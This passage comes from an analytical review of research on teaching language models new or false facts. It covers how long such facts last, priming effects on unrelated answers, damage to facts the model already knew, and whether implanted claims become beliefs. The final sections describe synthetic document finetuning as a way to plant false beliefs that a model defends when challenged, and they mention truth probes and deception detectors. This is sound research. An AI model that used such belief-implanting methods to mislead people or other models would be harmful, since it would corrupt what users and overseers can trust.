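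The least certain explanation is that the later training in the KCF experiments didn't interfere with the claims. Sun and colleagues found that the total weight changes from the KCF and from Alpaca were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.003, compared with 0.88 for two successive blocks of ten KCF presentations. However, any two unrelated changes to billions of weights are likely to be almost perpendicular. O'Neill and colleagues also tried to protect earlier facts by making each new set of added weights respond to different directions in the model's internal activity. This cut the overlap by more than half. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with this restriction and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to show that the restriction helped.

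A more direct test would be to teach a model the claim about Uranus and then continue training it on one of three datasets: ordinary queries, true statements about the origin of mammals, or other invented claims about where animals come from. If the model retained the claim only after training on ordinary queries, the claim's persistence in the original experiments would be due more to the choice of Alpaca than to any special property of KCFs.

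## Are facts that contradict common knowledge remembered better?

Sun and colleagues found that PaLM-8B remembered the five KCFs in the 2024 Outlandish set for longer than their mundane and jumbled versions. They concluded that models remember new facts best when the facts are moderately novel, between ordinary and random. The KCFs probably did last longer, but the experiment can't show that contradicting common knowledge was the reason. Later studies have found no consistent advantage for conflicting facts.

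### The "sweet spot" and the Wundt curve

The KCFs were the easiest to inject, and the model forgot them much more slowly than the mundane and jumbled versions. Sun and colleagues describe the KCFs as being in a "sweet spot" of novelty.

They compare this with human learning, since people hardly remember experiences that are very boring or far beyond their understanding. They call the pattern the Wundt curve, after the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, and cite *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration*, a paper by Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues on making space probes curious. The curve in that paper is a sketch of how interesting an observation is at different levels of novelty. Simple patterns soon become boring, while pure noise is always new but contains nothing to learn. According to *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being*, the classic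 Wundt curve relates the intensity of a stimulus to how pleasant people find it, so neither curve is about memory.

Studies that measure human memory directly can show the opposite pattern. In *Knowledge Is Power*, Greve, Cooper and colleagues (2018) showed people pairs of objects, such as two umbrellas and three shoes, and had them learn which object was worth more. For some pairs the rule stayed the same, for others it reversed on the last trial, and for others it changed too often for people to form an expectation. People were best at recognising the exact displays they had seen when the last trial had either confirmed or violated a rule they had learned. Memory was worst in between, when they had no clear expectation. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* also describes a substantial body of research showing memory advantages for both expected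 and surprising events.

Greve and colleagues illustrate the three conditions with a handbag that contains a wallet, a handbag that contains a tomato, and a bag that contains a tomato. The KCFs resemble the tomato in the handbag, and the jumbled texts are probably closest to the tomato in the bag, because they create no clear expectation to violate. The human results fit the finding that the model remembered KCFs longer than jumbled texts. But they also suggest that the model should have remembered the mundane texts well, which it did not. One possible reason is that some mundane texts have odd content, such as the insurance brokers who drift into dreams at a symphony concert.

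### What else could explain the result?

All five KCFs are absurd as well as false. One claims that clouds are sheep whose dreams become gnomes, and another that the ocean floor is a marketplace for symphony dreams. The model might have remembered them equally well if they had been just as strange without contradicting anything. Strange wording could protect a memory because similar wording rarely appears in later training. Alpaca probably contains many phrases like "has a single", each followed by a different word, but few like "riding the space".

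Five texts are also a small sample. If the three versions were equally memorable, each KCF would have a one-in-three chance of outlasting both of its controls. All five would do so in about one in 243 experiments, and at least three would in about 21% of experiments. Sun and colleagues plot medians and quartiles, which don't show how many of the five followed the pattern. Even if all five did, the texts are so similar in style that the result might not hold for more plausible false claims.

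The jumbled texts have a different problem because they lack grammar. After "riding the space", a model can use its knowledge of English to expect a noun, and then only has to learn which one. After "ago came 79", grammar gives it little help predicting the next word. If the model also saw each jumbled text in several different orders, the words before a keyword would have kept changing, leaving almost no stable pattern to learn. The jumbled texts may therefore have been harder to learn rather than easier to forget. Sun and colleagues also found KCFs the easiest to inject, so their comparison may mix differences in learning with differences in forgetting.

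The keywords in the mundane texts were probably more predictable before training, so the model had less to learn. This affects some measures more than others. Suppose each keyword competes with one other word, and training raises a mundane keyword's probability from 0.1 to 0.99 and a KCF keyword's from 0.0001 to 0.99. The keyword's raw score, relative to the other word's, rises by 6.8 in the mundane text and 13.8 in the KCF. If later training undoes 40% of each gain, the mundane keyword still has a probability of 0.87, while the KCF keyword falls to 0.28.

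Sun and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity, which depend on the final probabilities rather than the gains. The mundane keywords' head start should have helped them on both measures, so it doesn't explain why the KCFs did better and, if anything, makes the result more impressive. A KCF may still last longer because the model has to change its weights more to learn it, but that would be an effect of surprise, which can occur without contradiction.

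### A cleaner comparison

A better experiment would vary contradiction, strangeness and grammar separately. These made-up sentences all end with the same three words:

| Sentence | Contradicts common knowledge | Strange | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon Titania orbits the planet Uranus | No | No | Yes |
| The moon Velda orbits the planet Uranus | No | No | Yes |
| The moon Europa orbits the planet Uranus | Yes | No | Yes |
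| A baker mailed soup to the planet Uranus | No | Yes | Yes |
| The first mammals came from the planet Uranus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orbits moon the Europa the planet Uranus | No | Yes | No |

The most useful comparison is between Europa, which orbits Jupiter, and Velda, which doesn't exist. A researcher could try many invented names and choose one for which the model gives "Uranus" the same starting probability as for Europa. "Uranus" would then be equally surprising in both sentences, but only the Europa sentence would contradict a well-known fact.

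The researcher would need hundreds of such sets, with equally varied rewordings of every sentence. It would also help to train the model on each sentence until its keyword reached the same probability before measuring how quickly the model forgot it. Otherwise, a sentence could appear to be remembered longer only because the model had learned it better.

It might be possible to check automatically which claims conflict with a particular model's knowledge. Clemente and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort facts into known, new and conflicting, using GPT-2's internal activity and gradients. It was right 94.7% of the time for facts from pretraining, compared with about 33% for guessing. However, the new facts contained made-up names, so the classifier may partly have been recognising unfamiliar names.

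The 2025 Outlandish set solves some of these problems because 110 different texts share each keyword. But Sun and colleagues used it to measure memorization and priming immediately after learning, not how long the memories lasted. They found that priming increased as keywords became less probable, rather than peaking at intermediate probabilities.

"Remembered better" can mean that a model learns a fact faster, stays able to recite it for longer, or keeps to it when something challenges it. A conflicting fact might do well on one of these and badly on another.

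### Do models learn conflicting facts faster?

Clemente and colleagues found that models learned conflicting facts more slowly than new ones in full finetuning. With LoRA and a fixed amount of training, the models learned the conflicting facts less well.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports more mixed results. It describes a model trained on altered versions of facts, after it had already memorised the originals of some of them. After training, it gave the altered answer at least some of the time for 66.3% of the facts it had known and 55.6% of those it hadn't. So knowing a fact didn't prevent the model from learning a conflicting answer, and familiarity with the subject may even have helped. But the model gave the new answer alone for only 29.1% of the known facts, and for another 37.2% it gave both the old and the new answer, depending on the prompt.

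*From Memorization to Absorption* introduces two larger collections of documents, BLANK for facts missing from a model's knowledge and COUNTER for facts that contradict that knowledge. BLANK contains 776 real documents. Some are passages from the existing dataset TimeQA with questions that the model Qwen3-4B couldn't answer, and the rest are wiki pages created after the model's training data ended.

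To build COUNTER, the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to write a short encyclopedia article about each subject and treated the article as a record of the model's existing knowledge, including any mistakes. Gemini then replaced the names, dates and other details with plausible alternatives, keeping the subject and structure the same. Capcom released the video game *Resident Evil Village* in 2021, but one of the 252 resulting documents attributes it to an invented company called Aetheris Studios and gives the release year as 2034. COUNTER therefore tests contradiction using claims that are much less absurd than the KCFs.

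The researchers compared several training methods. Self-Tuning is a form of supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given texts and answers. Their own method, GRIN, begins with supervised training and then adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. For each question, the model generates eight answers, and the training program scores them together with a reference answer. Each answer i has an advantage

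Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄,

where Rᵢ is its reward and R̄ is the average reward of all nine answers. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all eight of the model's answers are wrong, the reference answer has an advantage of 8/9 and each wrong answer has −1/9. If all nine are correct, every advantage is zero and the model stops changing. The method is called "mixed-policy" because it combines the model's own answers with one from another source.

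The table shows accuracy on questions about single facts and on questions that require reasoning from several facts.

| Method | BLANK, single facts | COUNTER, single facts | BLANK, reasoning | COUNTER, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| No training, document in prompt | 76.5% | 84.1% | 36.6% | 45.4% |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5% | 35.1% | 7.1% | 30.5% |
| GRIN | 52.5% | 54.6% | 31.7% | 42.4% |

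The first two rows give a floor and a ceiling for each test. On single facts, Self-Tuning achieved 66% of the possible improvement for BLANK and 40% for COUNTER, while GRIN achieved 63% for BLANK and 64% for COUNTER. On reasoning questions, Self-Tuning did better on COUNTER, with 64% compared with 18% for BLANK. Whether the conflicting facts were easier or harder to learn depended on the training method and the type of question.

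The two collections also differ in ways unrelated to conflict. COUNTER's documents started as text generated by the model itself, so their style was already close to its usual output. Some of BLANK's reasoning questions came from TimeQA, which is known to be difficult, while a language model generated all of COUNTER's reasoning questions. The results show that a model can learn plausible conflicting facts about as well as unknown ones, but they don't show whether conflict itself helps or hurts.

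### Do conflicting facts last longer?

The BLANK and COUNTER experiments use a single round of training and don't test what the model remembers after further training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) followed a false passage and a true one through the rest of pretraining. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch 32 times, using eight random seeds for each of four versions of the training data. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in a batch.

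In the first version, the replacement included a 194-token passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly recorded with the Beatles. In the second, the passage was about Jimmie Nicol, a real drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr at eight shows in 1964. The third version contained random characters, and the fourth left the batch unchanged. Models with the same seed were identical up to that step, so any later difference between them came from the replacement.

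Before training the models, Speck and Shepard registered one main comparison, between the false passage and the true one. It measured the loss barrier, a property of the finished weights, rather than memory. They blended the weights of a model that had seen a passage with those of its unchanged twin in varying proportions, and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two models' losses. The average barrier was 0.153 for the false passage and 0.146 for the true one. This difference was well within chance (p = 0.51), although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.032.

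Speck and Shepard later added a test of memory. Fifty steps after the insertion, models that had seen one passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other. The average gain in log-probability per token was 0.039 for the false passage and 0.044 for the true one, which makes each token about 4% more likely. The gain appeared with all eight seeds for both passages. By the end of training, they could no longer detect the gain for either passage, or find a difference between the two.

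The evidence of forgetting is stronger for the false passage. Its early gain was 1.6 times the smallest effect the test could reliably detect at the end, so the test would probably have detected the gain if it had remained at full strength. For the true passage, the smallest detectable effect was 0.079, almost twice the early gain, so the model could have kept everything it learned about Nicol without the test detecting it.

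This experiment also doesn't directly test conflict with existing knowledge. By step 200, each model had trained on about 52 million tokens, or 2% of the total, and probably knew very little about who had played with the Beatles, so the false passage was likely new information rather than a contradiction. Nicol's full name appears four times in the training data and Harrington's never does, so the passages differ in how familiar their subjects are as well as in truth. Speck and Shepard registered the comparison as a test of truth and reinterpreted it as a test of familiarity after seeing the result, but one pair of passages can't separate the two.

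The 2024 comparison is therefore still the most direct evidence that KCFs last longer, but it covers only five absurd paragraphs followed by unrelated training. Different later training could change the result, as it did in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues. KCFs may be especially likely to be forgotten during pretraining, because ordinary text keeps repeating the true answer. A model that has learned that Europa orbits Uranus will probably be trained on more text about Europa and Jupiter, but not on any more text about Velda.

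### Do they survive a challenge?

Conflicting facts are at a disadvantage to merely new ones because the model can go back to its old answer. The COUNTER experiments include a mild test of this, which samples five answers to each single-fact question and counts a failure if the old belief appears in any of them. The failure rate was 89.9% before training, 38.1% after Self-Tuning, and 24.1% after GRIN. It was only 2.5% when the untrained model had the altered document in its prompt.

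The 24.1% figure is consistent with the old answer appearing in anywhere from about 5% to 24% of the model's individual answers. The share would be about 5% if every question were equally likely to bring back the old answer, and 24% if the model always gave it to some questions and never to the others. In either case, the model could still state some of its old beliefs after training, even when nobody disputed the new ones.

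Absurdity probably makes this problem worse. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports an experiment with 24 false claims in which a model adopted less plausible claims less fully. The probability the model gave a claim beforehand accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how fully it adopted the claim. So although the strangeness of the space toilet story may help a model recite it, that strangeness could also make the model less likely to defend the story when questioned.

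## Does learning a fabricated fact change unrelated answers?

After PaLM-8B learned the fabricated claim that mammals came to Earth 79 million years ago, it also gave the number 79 for how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and how much DNA they contain, although the KCF contains nothing about speed or DNA. Sun and colleagues reported this in 2024 and called it priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences a person's response to the next. The model had apparently learned to use "79" when a sentence about mammals needed a number.

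The mundane and jumbled versions caused significantly less priming. The mundane version also mentions "79 million years ago" in a sentence about mammals, so seeing the number in that context wasn't enough to produce the same effect. This comparison used only three prompts. A much larger experiment followed in 2025.

### Which texts cause the most priming?

Sun and colleagues trained a model separately on each of the 1,320 texts in the 2025 Outlandish set, starting from the same model each time. When the other training data came from Alpaca, the text appeared in 20 consecutive minibatches of eight, so the model saw it 20 times along with 140 other texts. With Wikipedia, it appeared in 40. They did all 1,320 training runs under each of ten conditions, for a total of 13,200. The models were two sizes of PaLM 2, a finetuned version of PaLM 2 called FLAN, Gemma-2B and Llama-7B.

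One of the texts says that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. It wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". Sometimes "vermilion" replaced an answer the model had been confident about, such as grey for sand.

Sun and colleagues wanted to predict before training which texts would cause priming. They compared eight measurements, including the text's length, its readability, the model's loss on the whole text, and the keyword's probability before training. The keyword's probability correlated most consistently with the logarithm of the priming score (the average factor by which the keyword's probability rises after unrelated prefixes), and less probable keywords had higher scores. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about 0.001 caused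 priming, while texts with more probable keywords caused very little. The same threshold appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, although they found it by looking at the data and have no theory that predicts it.

The rarity of some keywords doesn't explain this correlation, which also appears among the 110 texts that share a keyword.

Three presentations of a text were enough for the relationship between priming and keyword probability to appear, even when the text was shown only once every 20 minibatches, or once in 160 texts. The relationship also held when presentations were as far as 50 minibatches apart. When the model learned two texts with different themes at the same time, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

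The effect was strongest within a theme. A text about vermilion mainly affected answers to questions about colours, and had a much weaker but still detectable effect on answers about countries or jobs. Simpler false statements caused a narrower range of priming. Sun and colleagues tested 100 CounterFact statements about places and jobs, and none had effects as extreme as those of some Outlandish texts.

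The researchers also put each text in the prompt instead of training on it. The prompt introduced the text as a strange new story that was true and had many strange consequences, then gave the test prefix as if it began one of those consequences. Even with this framing, the relationship between keyword probability and priming was much weaker than after training, though it was still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician".

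### Making a keyword less surprising

The correlation doesn't prove that surprise causes priming. Texts with improbable keywords are also more likely to be false, or to use the keyword unnaturally, and either could be the real cause. Sun and colleagues therefore changed the probability of the keyword while keeping the claim the same. In their "stepping-stone" strategy, Gemini rewrote each text at greater length, with an explanation and a closely related word before the keyword.

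They compared this with two other ways of rewriting. The table shows what happened to a claim about bananas.

| Version | How the keyword appears |
|---|---|
| Original | "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion" |
| Stepping-stone | "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion" |
| Simple rewrite | "a fully ripened banana dominant hue is vermilion" |
| Consequences | Textbooks need revising and artists doubt their perception, because ripe bananas are vermilion |

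A model assigns "vermilion" a much higher probability after "red-orange". Sun and colleagues applied the method to the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. This reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The simple rewrites and the consequences reduced priming less.

This is good evidence that surprise matters, but a 75% reduction can still leave a large effect. A priming score of 100 would fall to 25, so the keyword would still be 25 times as likely as before training. It is unclear how many texts the experiment used. The main part of the paper gives 48, from all 12 keywords, but the appendix lists this experiment among those that used only four keywords, which would make 16.

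Some of the texts chosen for having the most priming probably scored high partly by chance, and would have scored lower in a second run even without rewriting. The simple rewrites are a useful comparison because this effect should lower their scores too.

The method may also move some of the priming to another word, since Sun and colleagues say it divides the surprise between the keyword and the words that lead up to it. A model trained on the new banana text might start describing sand as "red-orange", which the score for "vermilion" would not measure. They would have to track the intermediate words as well to find out.

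### What surprise doesn't explain

The simplest explanation for the correlation is that a model has to change more to learn a surprising word, and some of this change affects other contexts. Suppose training raises the probability of two keywords to 0.5, one from 0.1 and the other from 0.0001. The first keyword's raw score has to rise by 2.2 relative to the alternatives, and the second's by 9.2. If a fifth of each increase carried over to unrelated prefixes where the words were unlikely, the first keyword would become about 1.6 times as likely there and the second about 6.3 times as likely.

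Sun and colleagues tested whether priming increases as a model memorizes a text by measuring both scores over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts with larger gains in memorization also had larger gains in priming. Llama and Gemma did not show this link. Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference, because FLAN has the same architecture as PaLM 2 and its correlation was also significantly different. The test covered only a quarter of the usual 20 steps, so a link could still have developed later. Sun and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unknown.

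A second puzzle is that scrambled texts caused little priming in 2024, although the 2025 rule implies that they should cause a lot, because a model can hardly predict any word in them. The 120 scrambled texts in the 2025 set could have resolved this conflict. Sun and colleagues plot the average priming for every category and keyword, but they don't discuss the scrambled category or give figures for it. The overall correlation could hold even if scrambled texts were an exception, because they make up only one in 11 of the total.

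The two experiments also differ in ways that could affect their results. The 2024 experiment used an older model, minibatches of two texts instead of eight, and a number in the middle of the text as the keyword. In the 2025 set, even the scrambled texts end with their keyword.

Priming may depend on the words just before the keyword as well as on surprise, which could explain the 2024 result. The claim that "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion" is worded much like the test prefix "The color of polluted water is", so a model that learns to output "vermilion" after the first could easily do so after the second. A scrambled text that ends in "lullaby the hurricane vermilion" has no such phrase to reuse. Neither does the stepping-stone version of the banana claim, where the keyword follows "more accurately described as". Some of the reduction in priming could therefore come from the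 change in wording. Sun and colleagues didn't separate the effects of wording and surprise, but research on a related problem suggests that wording can make a large difference.

### Damage to facts the model already knew

Several studies have found that finetuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it worse at answering questions about facts it does know. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, a general term for plausible but false statements by a model. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found more hallucinations in both short answers and longer texts, and also after training on ordinary instruction data.

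In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them. They then finetuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and kept the other 1,000 for testing. In four further versions of the finetuning, they replaced the questions about one attribute, such as birth years, with questions about people the model had never seen, and left the questions about the other three attributes unchanged.

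The table shows average accuracy, calculated from their results for the four attributes. The last row uses real facts from Wikidata, an online database.

| Test questions | All training facts known | One attribute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known people, same attribute | 54.0% | 24.9% |
| Known people, other attributes | 54.0% | 52.5% |
| Real facts | 19.9% | 16.4% |

Training on unfamiliar people's birth years made the model much worse at giving the birth years of people it already knew, but barely affected its answers about their universities. The small effect on other attributes may be misleading, because the model was still practising those attributes with known people. It wasn't practising the real facts, and its accuracy on those fell more. The problem isn't limited to small models, since accuracy on the same attribute fell by about 74% of its original value in the much larger Qwen2.5-32B.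 This figure doesn't show whether size makes the damage worse, because the researchers trained the larger model for less time and at a lower learning rate.

Dang and colleagues also tested whether the damage spreads to questions with similar meaning or similar wording. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as which of two people died first, then tested it on different versions of those questions about known people. Some versions kept most of the wording but changed the meaning ("Who died later"), while others kept the meaning but changed the wording ("Identify which individual died at an earlier date").

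| Test question | Share of tokens in common | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. If priming works the same way, a false claim about bananas could affect an answer about water mainly because the two sentences have a similar structure.

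Dang and colleagues attribute the damage to changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it predicts the next one. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the name in the question and more to the words around it. When the researchers added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' output, the damage to the same attribute and to the real facts was much smaller.

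*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* complicates this explanation. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 real facts that it knew well and 8,000 that it didn't know, then tested it on other facts it knew well. They also tried training only the attention layers, or only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

| Training | Accuracy on the unknown facts | Accuracy on other known facts |
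|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | Not trained | 95.8% |
| Both kinds of fact, all layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Both kinds, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Both kinds, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Both kinds, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers, with the attention weights frozen, did as much damage as training the whole model. The model might still attend less to names, because changes in the feed-forward layers alter the input to the attention layers. But this result makes it less likely that the problem starts in the attention layers.

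Accuracy on the other known facts first rose to 93%, as the model got used to the question format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. It fell more, by about 21 points, on facts that the model had known less reliably. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, scored 11 to 12 points lower on well-known facts than they did when trained on known facts alone.

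Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The researchers trained the model on the known facts for one pass and saved a copy. For the rest of training, they penalised the model whenever its predictions moved away from the copy's. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less.

In a further test with 10,000 invented places, applying the penalty to only the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position limited the loss to about 3 points, compared with about 10 for 76 tokens chosen at random. So the damage seems to come from shifts among plausible answers, such as the names of different countries.

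Mixing in familiar facts can also help. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) added new facts to Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and got the best results when the training data mixed known and new facts. *How do language models learn facts?* found that when a model trained on new invented people, its performance on earlier ones fell quickly, before it had learned much about the new ones. Repeating some of the old facts only partly prevented this.

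The order of training may matter too. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown people and then on known people, who made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known people. Training on the same data in random order worked less well. The test did not include the known people used in training, so the model must have kept much of its knowledge of the test people and only become worse at retrieving it.

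### Is this the same effect as priming?

Priming and damage to known facts can come from the same change in a model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* includes a simplified theory of how this could happen. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece. To a first approximation, one training step changes the raw score of a country y as the answer for Milan by

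δ = η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩.

Here η is the learning rate. Each u is the direction in the model's output representing a country, and ū is the average of these directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. Each k is the model's internal representation of a city. The first inner product measures how strongly the step pushes the model toward the answer y. The second measures how similar the representations of the two cities are, and therefore how much of this effect carries over to Milan.

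If y is Greece, the step usually makes Greece more likely as the answer for Milan, which is priming. If Greece becomes more likely than Italy, the model has also stopped answering correctly. A keyword can become 500 times as likely without becoming more likely than the correct answer, so priming can occur without lowering accuracy.

The formula also gives a reason why surprising keywords might spread further. The push fades once the model gives "Greece" a high probability for Bergadena, so a more surprising answer needs more strong pushes before the model learns it. This explanation again assumes that priming follows memorization, which the results for Llama and Gemma don't support.

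The two effects also seem to have different causes. The probability of the answer was the best predictor of priming, but the choice of answer hardly affected the damage to known facts. The experiment with a million invented places also tested invented countries and random codes as answers. With realistic place names, the model lost 38 points on known facts when the answers were real or invented countries, and 41 when they were codes. With codes as place names, it lost about 4 points for all three types of answer. A random code should be much less probable than "Greece", at least at first, so the priming results would suggest a larger difference between codes and countries.

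How closely the new places resembled real ones mattered much more. In the smaller test with several kinds of names, the loss was 10.3 points with fully realistic names, 7.2 when random code replaced one part of the name, 3.8 when it replaced two parts, and 2.1 with codes alone.

These results may not contradict the priming experiments, because the training was so different. A model that learns a million places sees each kind of answer many times, so even codes soon stop being surprising. The new answers also vary, so they push the model in many directions, whereas every presentation in a priming experiment pushes it toward the same word.

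Accuracy also doesn't show which wrong answer the model gave. If a model trained on new birth years gets an old one wrong, it may have given a year from the new data or some other year. Only a year from the new data would be priming in the sense of Sun and colleagues. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the wrong answers about earlier facts contained something from a fact taught later, which is some evidence that the two effects overlap. But those models learned one fact at a time, and nobody has made the same count for models that learn thousands of facts together.

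A direct comparison would need both measurements in the same experiment. For example, a researcher could teach a model that bananas are vermilion, then ask it the colours of 100 other things that it had answered correctly beforehand. The number of wrong answers would measure the damage, and the number of those that were "vermilion" would show how much of it came from priming.

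## Does the model believe the fact or only repeat it?

A language model can predict every word of a false claim without treating the claim as true. Many models can continue the scene in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* where Alice plays croquet with a flamingo, but they don't list flamingos as equipment when someone asks how to take up croquet. Keyword tests only check whether a model can continue a text. If PaLM-8B predicts "Uranus", it may now treat the claim about mammals as true, or it may have memorised the next word in that document.

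*Believe It or Not* describes much more demanding tests. The researchers trained a model on false claims, then examined whether it used them in other tasks, defended them, and represented them internally like true statements. The model did well on most of these tests when the claims were plausible, but often failed when they contradicted basic knowledge.

### What "belief" means in these tests

The tests don't depend on whether a language model has beliefs the way people do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a practical definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F, unlike an actor who has only learned to say so for a play, will set the oven to 450°F, expect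 bakers to need thick gloves, and object to a recipe that gives 350°F.

Belief depth is the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. *Believe It or Not* divides it into three properties:

- generality, or use of the claim in tasks that are only indirectly about it
- robustness, or resistance to doubt and argument
- internal representation, or similarity to true statements in the model's internal activity

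The first two fit Dennett's definition well. The third draws more on the rival view that a belief must be some structure inside the system. Dennett's definition allows a model to have a belief that nobody can locate in its activity.

### How the researchers implanted the claims

They used 24 claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F |
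| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

The knowledge cutoff is the date when the model's training data ends. Claims about later events are new to the model but contradict nothing in that data, so only the other three grades resemble KCFs. The egregious grade is also very mixed, since it includes both bad advice, such as baking a cake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C), and the claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places.

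Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description for the cake claim also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The main method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), turns such a description into training data. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim, at a cost of roughly $80.

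The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, usually on one claim at a time. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and didn't train the model to predict the tag. Without the web pages and the tag, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The researchers compared SDF with two other methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and they used the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the description into single sentences and wrote each into the model's weights with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. Splitting caused problems because a sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but identifying it makes the sentence longer and the edit less precise.

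### Does the model use the claim?

The tests of generality ask about the claim only indirectly. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven or make a web page with a recipe. It also had to describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends partly on how hot they run.

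Both SDF and prompting caused the model to use most of the claims in such tasks, although egregious claims worked less well in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed to do this. SDF sometimes also changed the model's answers on matters well beyond the claim itself. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law, for instance, changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

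Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear responses from the score. In the estimation task, a response counted as unclear if it never mentioned a distinguishing detail, such as the oven temperature. If 80 of 100 responses are unclear, 15 assume the false 450°F and 5 assume the true 350°F, the score is 15/20, or 75%, even though only 15% of all responses used the false claim. A high score therefore shows that the model usually uses the false version when it uses either one, but not how often the false claim affects its work.

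A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well as a model trained on 40,000 varied documents, but it used the claim much less in indirect tasks. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model facts in sequence and found a related gap between stating a fact and using it.

### Does the model defend the claim?

Prompting and SDF gave very different results once the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text that agreed with the false claim and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third, Claude argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

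When challenged, SDF models usually kept asserting the claims, except for some of the egregious ones. Prompted models often dropped the claims. Under the first kind of challenge, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

The debates may have been an easier test than they sound. In the published debate with the SDF model about Kansas, Claude argues that a four-point margin was too narrow for an abortion ban to take effect immediately. This is a weak argument, and Claude doesn't mention that 59% of voters rejected the amendment. The SDF model could answer with details from its training documents, such as high turnout in rural counties.

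Stronger evidence had much more effect. When the researchers faked a web search result with a detailed account of the true facts, SDF models gave up many of their false claims. However, a fake search result with the *false* account had a similar effect on the original Llama model, which had never trained on the claims. The SDF claims were therefore not clearly more fragile than real knowledge in this test, since an authoritative-looking source could easily override both.

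Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but it still chose 450°F. Models switched between the false claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They may have had little training in questioning their own assumptions, and later models could be given such training.

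The results also varied within a single model. The model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A keyword test, or even an ordinary question, would have found only the first behaviour.

### Truth probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. For each statement, the researchers recorded the activity at one layer of the network as a list of numbers, a. A linear probe gives the statement a score

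s = w·a + b,

and converts it into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

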